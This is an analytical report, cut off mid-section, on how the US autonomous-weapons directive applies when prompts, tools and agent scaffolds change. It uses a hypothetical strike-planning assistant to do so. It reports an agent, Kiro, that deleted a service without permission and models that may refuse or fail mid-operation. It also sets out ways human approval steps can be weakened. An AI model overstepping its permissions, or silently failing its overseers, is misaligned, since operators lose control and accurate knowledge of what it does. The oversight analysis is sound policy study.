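# How autonomous-weapon reviews apply when prompts, tools and agent software change

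## How the United States reviews autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It covers weapons that do some or all of the work of finding and attacking targets themselves. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The department (which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023.

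After officials approve a weapon built around a general-purpose AI model, someone can edit the model's instructions, connect it to a new tool or alter the software that turns its output into action. The weapon may then do more without a person than it did when it was approved, even though the model and the munition are the same. Whether such a change needs a new approval depends first on which weapons the rules cover and what exactly the officials approve.

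### From 2012 to 2023

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on November 21, 2012. Its central rule was that weapon designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2017 amendment only updated titles and references. The department's current text, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023 and kept the central rule.

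The analyst Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, called the reissue the first major update of the policy. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with added ethical principles, a flowchart and a new working group to help officials through the process. But Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that the department had clarified its policy without changing it substantially.

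A few of the Department of Defense's 2023 edits to its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons changed which weapons need senior approval. The 2012 policy exempted supervised defensive weapons if they protected manned installations and platforms and did not select humans as targets. The 2023 policy limits the exemption to weapons that target materiel, meaning equipment, but extends it to those that protect drones and uncrewed vessels. The 2012 policy also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from starting to choose its own targets if it lost the link to its operator. The 2023 policy has no equivalent sentence. It adds a modification clause on when a changed version of an approved weapon needs another senior review.

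### Three kinds of weapon

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the definitions depend on what the operator decides, and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is.

An autonomous weapon system can, after someone activates it, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, ended with "human operator." Dropping "human" made no practical difference because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

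An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It still counts as autonomous because it can select and attack targets without waiting for an operator to act.

The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon's software may track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition in, provided the operator decides which targets to attack. A specific target group is a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, for example, but not a type of tank. A drone sent against a column that its operator has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous. The same drone would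 be autonomous if it were sent to search a valley for any tank of a given model and attack what it found.

The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its users intend it to do. A weapon whose software could choose targets, but whose settings make it wait for a person, does not clearly fit either definition.

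### The two approvals

The first approval comes before formal development. For the Pentagon's largest purchases, called major defense acquisition programs, formal development begins at a decision point named Milestone B. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation phase. Earlier research needs no senior approval.

The second approval comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. This approval is required however the weapon was acquired, so a prototype used in operations needs it just as a mass-produced missile does. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

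Three officials must agree at each of the two stages. The 2012 directive named the same three for both: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The 2023 version replaces the Chairman with the Vice Chairman and brings in a different under secretary at each stage. The table lists the current signers and the main points they must verify under Section 4 of the directive.

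| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations of the weapon, its interface, its doctrine and its training show that they can |
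| Limits of time and area | The design keeps engagements within limits that match commanders' intentions; otherwise the weapon stops or asks an operator | No separate item, though the directive's general testing rule covers the point |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned way of using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
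| Operator interface | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| Monitoring | No separate item | A monitoring regime is in place for changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Legal review | Preliminary review complete | Review complete |

The officials also check at both stages that the program has addressed the risk of failures and, if the weapon uses AI, that it is consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI.

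Much of the first approval concerns designs and plans, while the second requires demonstrated results. The Department of Defense wants proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a system to correct unintended behavior discovered during operations, so it clearly expected software to change after approval. The monitoring that the officials verify covers the operating environment, data inputs and use. The service that owns the weapon has a separate duty to watch for design changes that call for more testing, though more testing does not by itself mean a new senior review.

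A military service that is unsure whether its weapon needs senior approval can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which has representatives from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. The group advises the three officials who decide on approval.

### Senior review, legal review and testing

Senior review is a policy decision by three officials on whether an autonomous weapon meets the directive's conditions for development or fielding. In a legal weapons review, a lawyer examines whether a new or modified weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. Test and evaluation is the technical work of checking whether hardware and software perform as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat them.

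Semi-autonomous weapons also need a lawyer's approval and a test program, even when they do not go through the senior review.

### What escapes the senior review

The directive, including its design and testing rules, does not apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (with a laser or a wire, for example), mines or unexploded ordnance. The 2023 text also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which the 2012 text did not list. Of these exclusions, this one is the most relevant to software that recommends targets to people but does not itself release a weapon.

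Other weapons remain under the directive but need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend an installation with personnel, or a platform with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, so long as they engage only materiel;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again against materiel only;
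- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as in some forms of electronic attack.

The first exemption in the 2023 text covers purely semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon that also has an autonomous mode still needs senior review, unless its autonomous use fits another exemption. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes the review as a requirement for covered "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", which is close to the 2012 wording.

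Pentagon acquisition guidance is supposed to require a written determination that a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. Once the weapon is fielded, the commanders who run US operations around the world must ensure that, without specific approval, nobody uses or modifies it in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the two approvals may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require the review to be held later. In 2012 the Department of Defense expressly barred the Deputy Secretary from waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits that bar, but it covers only the senior review's requirements, and another part of the directive still requires the services to conduct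 legal reviews. The most natural reading is that a weapon still needs a legal review when the senior review is waived. The Congressional Research Service reports that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires notice to Congress of any waiver.

### Whether the policy requires a "human in the loop"

Many people believe that US policy requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects each target or target group before the weapon attacks. Defense officials sometimes describe it that way too. In June 2026 an unnamed official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

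The directive contains no such requirement. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets with no further human input, and officials may approve such a weapon through the senior review. In a primer, the Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. It adds that "human judgment over the use of force" means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. The "appropriate" level of judgment is not fixed. In a 2018 paper quoted in the primer, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

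The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon and is responsible for the result. That reading is closer to the text, which requires people who authorize or operate these weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. But under that reading, a commander who launches a weapon to search for targets over several hours has exercised judgment without seeing any of the targets.

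Removing an approval step, where software must wait for a person's decision, may turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Removing the step does not by itself violate the policy, but a weapon that became autonomous would need senior review unless an exemption or waiver applied.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which seeks faster military adoption of AI. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and called for a review of the directive every year after that. The update is to account for AI systems' rapidly evolving capabilities and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum leaves open whether the two approvals, the definitions or the exemptions should change.

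Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the pace of the policy revision. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) questioned whether the Pentagon had sufficiently analyzed how changes might increase the risks to US troops, and asked how the new policy text would prevent friendly fire. The letter was dated June 12 and asked for answers by June 26, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

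No revised directive was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The latest dated account of its status is *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), which described the update as pending on July 24, before the deadline. Later news about the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons does not settle whether the revised directive was issued. For example, a December 2 article, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), covered preparations for a new four-star headquarters for drones and robotic weapons but did not mention the directive.

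The January 2023 text is the latest published version of the directive, but the department could have finished a revision without publishing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, describing the change and giving the reasons for it, but that notice need not be public.

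## How prompts, tools and agent software change a model's autonomy

A large language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or launch a drone unless other software reads its output and carries out the instructions there. This surrounding software, the scaffold, consists of the prompts, tools, permissions, memory, control loop and approval steps that turn the model's output into action. A model and its scaffold together make an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly defines an agent as a compound software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment.

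### From text to action

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks an assistant built on such a model whether there are missile launchers near a bridge. Before the question reaches the model, the scaffold attaches the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's job and its limits. The analyst may never see this prompt. It usually comes with a list of tools, such as a search of recent drone imagery, and the details the model must supply to use each one.

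The model may reply with an answer or produce a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. For example, a call might request a search of the last six hours of imagery at particular coordinates. The scaffold checks the call against the agent's permissions, which determine what data the agent can read, what it can alter and which other systems it can reach. If the permissions allow the search, ordinary software runs it and adds the results to the text that the model receives next. The model then responds again, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer, the scaffold reaches its step limit, or the software reaches an approval step and must wait for a person.

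A developer can raise the limit on how many steps an agent takes, or have the agent start whenever new imagery arrives instead of when an analyst asks a question. Both edits let the agent do more without a person, and the model stays the same.

Memory can change an agent's behavior even when nobody edits its prompt, tools or software. A language model retains nothing between sessions unless the agent software saves notes and feeds them back to it. If an agent has saved a note that the commander wants a certain type of truck treated as a target, the note may still influence the agent's answers a week later, when the order no longer holds.

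Developers can also connect several agents, so that one searches imagery and passes possible targets to another, which matches them with weapons. Feng and colleagues count an AI system as a "user" if its request sets another agent to work. An agent that always waits for its user's approval may therefore be waiting for other software. The agent is under human control only if the scaffold requires a person to give that approval.

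Where the developer puts the approval step also matters. A system prompt that tells the model to ask before using a tool works only if the model follows the instruction. A stronger design blocks the tool in code until a person approves its use. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) recounts a civilian case in which an Amazon agent, Kiro, reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. The software did not require Kiro to wait for a person's permission.

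### Who can change what, and how quickly

The vendor trains the model and releases new versions. A developer, often a contractor working for a military program office, builds the scaffold, connects the tools and sets the permissions. A unit in the field can make any changes the developer allows, which may include editing prompts, replacing reference documents and even adding new agents. An edited prompt takes effect at the next request. Connecting a new tool may take an afternoon if the system it connects to already has a suitable interface, and months if it needs new security approvals. Each of these changes produces a new configuration, which is one exact combination of model version, scaffold settings, data sources and connected weapons.

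Some military software lets users build and change AI functions themselves. Palantir builds Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the platform includes a tool for building, testing and releasing functions that run on language models, with no programming required. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying of the department's algorithms that the "operational community then takes the process and they reconstruct it" to improve things. Stanley did not say whether anyone retests the reconstructed process.

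The clearest figures on how quickly people create agents come from office work. Agent Designer, a Google tool on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, lets any of the department's three million personnel build an agent without coding and share it "for immediate deployment", according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. Breaking Defense reported that users built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. These agents draft reports and analyze data on unclassified networks, so the count is little evidence of how freely a unit could edit weapon software, but it does show how quickly configurations multiply once people without programming skills can create them. An intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge, and the outlet's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026)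 adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

Models change quickly too. In a January 9 AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered arrangements with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He also told program managers to require modular designs so that other companies can replace components without the main contractor's help.

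How long it takes to replace a model depends on what is already in place. Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, describing the connection of a new vendor to classified systems as a lot of work. Both accounts can be true if the first connection is slow and the switch itself is quick.

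The vendor of an ordinary commercial service can replace the model on its own servers, and customers may notice only that the answers have changed. Classified networks appear to be different. The AI company Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it cannot monitor or shut down its Claude models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If so, a new version of Claude reaches such a network only when the government or a contractor installs it, which gives the military a chance to test it first.

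### Capability and autonomy

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its autonomy is what it may do without asking. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They illustrate this with an agent that has a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI, and describe five ways of building it. The designs differ in the role they leave to the user:

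- Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any point.
- Consultant: the agent does most of the planning and work but turns to the user for expertise and preferences. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take over.
- Approver: the agent involves the user only when it gets stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need consent.
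- Observer: the agent does everything. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

Here, "operator" means a person who directs the work at the lowest level of autonomy. In Directive 3000.09, it means anyone who operates a weapon, however autonomous the weapon is.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision has high autonomy and little agency. Both matter for weapons. An assistant that counts vehicles overnight with nobody watching has more autonomy than one that can send a drone to a target but must wait for a person's approval each time. However, a mistake by the vehicle counter is much less likely to kill someone directly.

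Capability and autonomy are harder to separate in practice than the definitions suggest. A better model gets stuck less often, so it may finish more tasks without help under the same settings. A new tool can create situations that the designers of the approval steps did not consider. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state an agent's maximum level of autonomy, and a change to the model, prompts, tools or operating environment could invalidate a certificate. Their paper is a conceptual framework. They outline a test of how much human help an agent needs to complete a task, but they report no results from it.

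The five roles also leave out how much attention the person pays. Feng and colleagues warn that users may approve actions without examining them closely. They point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses much the same risk as one that can earn it without approval.

### An invented example

The strike-planning assistant below is hypothetical. It works with loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they receive a target and then dive into it. All five versions of the assistant use the same munition, and versions A to D use the same model.

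| Version | What changed | What the assistant does | Who still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting point: the assistant can read imagery and nothing else | Answers questions about imagery | The operator finds and picks every target and sends its coordinates to a munition |
| B | A new system prompt, and a tool that adds entries to a target list | Nominates targets | The operator picks each target and sends the coordinates |
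| C | The approval screen accepts a whole list at once | Nominates targets in batches | The operator approves the batch, with or without examining each target, and sends the coordinates |
| D | A tasking tool that sends coordinates to munitions, and an approval step that treats 30 seconds of silence as consent | Nominates targets and sends their coordinates | The operator can object within 30 seconds; otherwise the assistant's choice stands |
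| E | The vendor's model update; the scaffold is the same as in D | Nominates targets but refuses or fails to use the tasking tool | The operator must decide and send the coordinates by hand, after noticing that the assistant has not |

The model in Version A could already recognize a launcher if someone asked about the right image. Version B adds little to that ability, but it changes where the model's output goes and who starts the search. The operator now begins with the assistant's suggestions instead of the raw imagery.

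B and C use the same model, prompt and tools, and differ only in the screen. But an operator with ten minutes to approve a batch of 40 targets has 15 seconds for each, and can approve them all without looking at any.

If the operator steps away or loses the connection, no strike follows in Version C, but in Version D the strike goes ahead unless the developer has added a separate check that someone is there. The operator can also have less than the full 30 seconds to judge each target. If the assistant nominates a target every five seconds, six countdowns run at once and the operator has an average of five seconds for each.

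On Feng and colleagues' scale, the person is an operator in Versions A and B and an approver in Version C. Version D falls between approver and observer, because the person can stop individual strikes but does not have to approve any. How Directive 3000.09 applies depends largely on whether someone who approves a batch or stays silent for 30 seconds has "selected" the targets.

### Why lost autonomy can be dangerous

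Version E has less autonomy than Version D, but switching to it may not be safer. A crew that has worked with Version D for months will have organized itself around that version, perhaps with fewer people at the screens and little recent practice in sending coordinates by hand. After the update, the model might refuse a tasking request or make a tool call in a slightly different format that the scaffold rejects. If the screen shows only that the countdown has ended, the crew may wrongly believe a munition is on its way to a launcher that is about to fire on friendly troops.

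Once the crew discovers that the tasking tool has stopped working, they have to do its work by hand in a hurry, which makes mistakes more likely. Someone might also rewrite the prompt until the tool works again, which would restore the lost autonomy in a configuration that nobody has tested.

Michael, who takes part in the senior review as under secretary, has worried publicly about a future operation in which "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" and American personnel were left at risk (Fortune, 2026). Stone reported for Reuters that Michael also said a model could theoretically "just stop in the middle of an operation" under the Pentagon's AI contracts if an operator violated the terms of service.

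Anthropic's court filing is evidence against a remote shutdown of Claude on classified networks, although Anthropic was a party to the dispute. The filing does not rule out that the installed model could refuse a request. Training affects which requests a model refuses, so a new version may refuse requests that the old one carried out.

### Known military use in 2026

Maven Smart System is the best-documented case. Its users can select an AI-detected target, compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike it, order the strike and watch the result, all in one interface. According to CSIS, language models add assistants that answer questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a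 day. These figures cover the whole platform, and specialized image-recognition software does most of the detection, so they do not measure what language models contributed.

Claude was the first leading commercial model on classified networks, and CSIS reports that Claude had powered Maven's language-model functions up to the time CSIS wrote its explainer. The Pentagon then moved to phase Claude out after a dispute over contract terms, though a court later ruled in Anthropic's favor, according to Open's *The Claude War*. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not tell whose models, if any, would run in Maven.

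In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That would put it close to Version B. Hegseth's January memorandum had described the project more broadly, as battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

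The Army is also testing agents for battle planning in a research system called COA-GPT. Its developers built it so researchers can swap AI components without rebuilding the rest, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

None of these accounts describes a language-model agent that releases a weapon without a person's order. But Maven already includes both language-model assistants and the function for ordering a strike. The public descriptions do not explain what permissions separate the two, or who can change those permissions.

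## The view that the current directive already covers software changes

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by what they do, not how engineers built them, so some people who know the directive well conclude that it needs small repairs at most. If a change lets a weapon choose and attack targets by itself, the weapon is autonomous and needs senior review, whether the change was to a circuit, a line of code or a prompt.

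### Who defends the directive

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, called the new text "not a major policy change" when it came out in January 2023. The year before, he had said that the old directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, described the senior review as a simple checklist based on existing rules. A developer has to show that the weapon works and that forces can use it lawfully, as with any other weapon. One of his examples involves a software update. The Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside crewed jets, with the pilot overseeing any use of force, and Horowitz imagines a second generation that may attack enemy bombers on its own. He argues that before the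 Air Force fielded it with that much autonomy, testing would have shown that the updated software could target the right aircraft accurately. But a program office would presumably deliver that update as part of a new aircraft, which is very different from a unit making a routine edit to a prompt.

Horowitz is open to revising the directive. In June 2026 he said "it makes sense for policy to adapt as the technology changes", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the same outlet that the parts on AI could use an update because officials wrote them shortly after the release of ChatGPT. He thought modest changes were feasible in 90 days, but a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly.

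Tan took a similar position in July, saying that the directive needs tighter definitions but not a wholesale overhaul. Senator Gallego called the existing procedures rigorous and worried about a revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or leave commanders less room for judgment.

Neither Tan nor Horowitz works through what happens when someone edits a prompt or adds a tool, so the case that the directive already covers these changes rests mainly on the directive's wording.

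### What the text requires

The modification clause, in paragraphs 1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a, applies to an autonomous weapon that has already passed a senior review. A changed version needs a new review if its algorithms, intended missions, intended operating environments, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". Officials must then repeat both approvals, even if the original weapon is already in service. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) called the clause "particularly consequential", partly because it gives guidance on which changes matter.

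Under a separate rule, if someone modifies a weapon that has never had a senior review and the result is autonomous, officials must review it unless an exemption applies. The rule does not include the word "substantially", so a one-line edit is enough if it makes the weapon autonomous. If a developer starts with an assistant that waits for a person and later loosens that restriction, this rule will apply before the modification clause does.

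Both rules depend on somebody submitting the changed weapon for approval. Paragraph 2.12 also requires the commanders who run US operations to use each weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Under 2.12.c, they must keep exempt weapons within their exemptions unless they have specific approval to do otherwise. A commander whose staff add a tool to a fielded system is therefore responsible for checking whether the tool changes the weapon's category.

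### Testing after a change

The testing rules in Section 3 also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, so they cover many changes that never reach the three senior officials. After a weapon's initial operational tests (trials under realistic conditions), any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to show that critical safety features still work. The tests must also identify any new operating states and "other relevant changes". The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how much of this testing a program must do.

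Scharre notes that the Department of Defense's 2012 directive gave specific guidance on how to test software, while the 2023 version leaves the choice of method more open. He considers this flexibility important because the technology changes so fast. Testers must check that engineers can reprogram a weapon's AI quickly, whether or not the weapon needs senior review.

NOTUS reported that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. That is correct if "protocols" means step-by-step procedures, which Section 3 leaves to guidance from the chief digital and AI officer and standards from the test director. But Section 3 requires rigorous tests of whether the AI is robust, and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed.

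### Applying the text to the strike-planning assistant

The five versions of the invented strike-planning assistant can be used to test the directive's wording. Suppose the loitering munition has passed its legal review and testing as a semi-autonomous weapon but has never had a senior review.

Version A is easy. The assistant only answers questions, so the munition is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

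In Version B the assistant nominates targets, which the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows. The operator still picks each target, so the new prompt and tool do not trigger a senior review.

Version C, where the operator approves a whole list at once, probably stays semi-autonomous too. Each entry is an individual target and the directive sets no minimum time for considering it, so an operator who approves 40 targets in one click has, at least formally, selected each of them. The general rule that designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" still applies, and a tester could object that 15 seconds per target is too little. But the three senior officials would not review Version C unless someone asked them to.

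The answer would change if the list contained descriptions instead of individual launchers. If the operator approved an entry such as "all launchers of this model in the valley", and the assistant then found the launchers and had munitions attack them, the weapon would be autonomous. A model of launcher is not a "specific target group", so the operator would have left the selection to software. Changing what a list entry may contain can therefore matter more than changing the AI model. Scharre considers the definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the 2023 text.

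Tan describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The same question could arise with versions B and C if a launcher drives away between the operator's approval and the strike and the assistant updates the coordinates by itself.

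Version D sends coordinates to the munitions if the operator stays silent for 30 seconds. If the assistant and the munitions count as one weapon system, that system is autonomous, because it can select and engage a target while the operator does nothing. The argument that a silent operator has selected the target is weak, because an autonomous weapon is one that needs no "further intervention by an operator", and silence is not an intervention. The operator's chance to object makes Version D operator-supervised at most, and so still autonomous.

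Version D therefore needs senior review unless it fits an exemption, and nobody has to decide whether it differs "substantially" from Version C. The most likely exemption is the one for supervised weapons that defend drones against equipment. A program office could claim that the launchers threaten American drones nearby. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in that exemption, since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could qualify. Planning strikes is far from the usual meaning of "defending", but the directive doesn't clearly limit the term.

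Suppose officials approve Version D and the vendor's model update then turns it into Version E, which refuses or fails to send coordinates. A new model is a change to the "system algorithms", so the modification clause is relevant. But Version E does less than the officials approved, and an approval that included a function seems to cover a weapon that has lost it. The update probably needs testing but not a new senior review. The loss would still count as a "failure" under the directive, which defines the term to include "degradation or loss of intended functionality". Only testing can show whether an update has produced Version E or an assistant that nominates twice as many targets.

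### How much is "substantially"?

The modification clause has no threshold or worked example to show when a difference is substantial. The service that owns the weapon makes the first judgment. It can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group for advice but does not have to. Two services could reach opposite but defensible conclusions about the same model update.

Defenders can reply that the earlier approval gives the clause a standard for judging changes, and that the vagueness comes mostly from how officials write their approvals. If officials approved one model version with two named tools and a person confirming each target, an engineer can compare the current configuration with that description and list every difference. But if they approved "an AI-enabled system for striking mobile launchers", almost any changed version will still fit the description.

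This reply has merit, but the directive does not require an approval to record the configuration in any particular detail. The closest provision is in the department's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 text incorporates. They call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout the system's life. Software that recognizes one type of ship can meet that standard more easily than a general-purpose model, whose uses depend on what people ask it to do.

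A more practical problem is that the clause requires approval before "formal development" and again before fielding. A prompt edit doesn't go through formal development in the usual sense, with steps such as a preliminary design review. The directive's flow chart also starts when someone proposes a weapon or a modification for development or fielding, and a unit that edits a prompt on a weapon already in service may not think it is proposing anything. The definition of fielding supports the defenders' view, because the first operational use of a substantially changed version is arguably a new fielding. But a busy unit is unlikely to reach that reading without help.

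### What the clause does not name

The modification clause does not mention prompts, tools or permissions. Defenders of the current directive answer that, in many cases, the clause names what such edits alter. A prompt that tells the assistant to nominate fuel trucks as well as launchers changes the intended targets. A tool that adds a second kind of strike may change the intended mission. A list of technical components would soon be out of date, whereas "missions" and "targets" will mean the same thing in ten years.

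That answer fails for changes to the operator's role. Suppose the officials approve Version D with its 30-second countdown, and a developer later cuts the countdown to five seconds. The model, mission, environment, targets and expected countermeasures stay the same, but the operator now has almost no chance to stop a bad strike. The directive defines its categories by the operator's role, but the modification clause does not include that role among the characteristics it compares.

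A defender could say that the countdown is part of the "system algorithms" because it is a rule that the software follows. Officials must also verify before fielding that the interface lets operators exercise appropriate judgment. A reviewer could require another review on that basis, but a program manager who wanted to avoid one could say that the algorithm is the model and the countdown is a setting. Adding a few words about the operator's role to the clause would settle the matter, and is the kind of modest update that Shanahan had in mind.

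### Intentions and undeclared capabilities

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and is therefore exempt from senior review, depends on what its users intend. This test makes sense for a missile, because its designers decide early what it is for. It is less reliable when someone can add a capability without declaring any intention.

For example, a developer might install the tasking tool in Version C to run a test and then forget to remove it. The system prompt includes an instruction not to use the tool. The weapon can now attack without an operator if the model uses the tool anyway, although nobody intends it to. Because the exemption depends on intended use, the program office can keep treating the weapon as exempt.

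Tan reports that militaries already field some weapons as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone" although their hardware and software could do more. For example, Tan writes that the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. In Tan's reading of the directive, a weapon is fully autonomous if it is both able and authorized to select and engage targets without a person.

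Supporters of this view reply that the military is good at controlling authorization. Someone has to record in writing that a weapon qualifies for its exemption, and the commanders' duty in 2.12.c forbids using or modifying the weapon in a way that takes it outside that exemption. A soldier who switches an Altius to attack without permission would be disobeying orders, which no definition can prevent.

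But the directive does not require anyone to renew the written record after a later edit. Scharre compares the directive to a box that programs must check during acquisition, so that no weapon goes unreviewed. An edit made in the field does not go through that check. The commander is responsible for such edits, but can prevent only those that somebody reports or the software logs.

People also remove approval steps for ordinary reasons. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Horowitz, Schneider said he got tired of pressing the same key whenever the coding agent Claude Code asked for permission to act, so he found a setting that accepted every request automatically. He said it had worked fine so far and saved time. This is one person's experience of writing software, and military systems have stricter controls. Still, he made his agent more autonomous without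 thinking of it as a change to the agent, and a rule that depends on people's intentions would not have covered the change.

### Operating states

The testing rules use terms from control engineering. An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix records which states a system can move between. Each new or revised state needs tailored testing, and a change to the matrix may require the military to test the whole system again.

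Suppose engineers describe the strike-planning assistant with three yes-or-no variables: whether it has nominated a target, whether the target has been selected for attack, and whether the munition has its coordinates. Three such variables give 2³ = 8 possible states, and a matrix with 8 × 8 = 64 entries. The software rules out most of those moves. The ones that matter are these:

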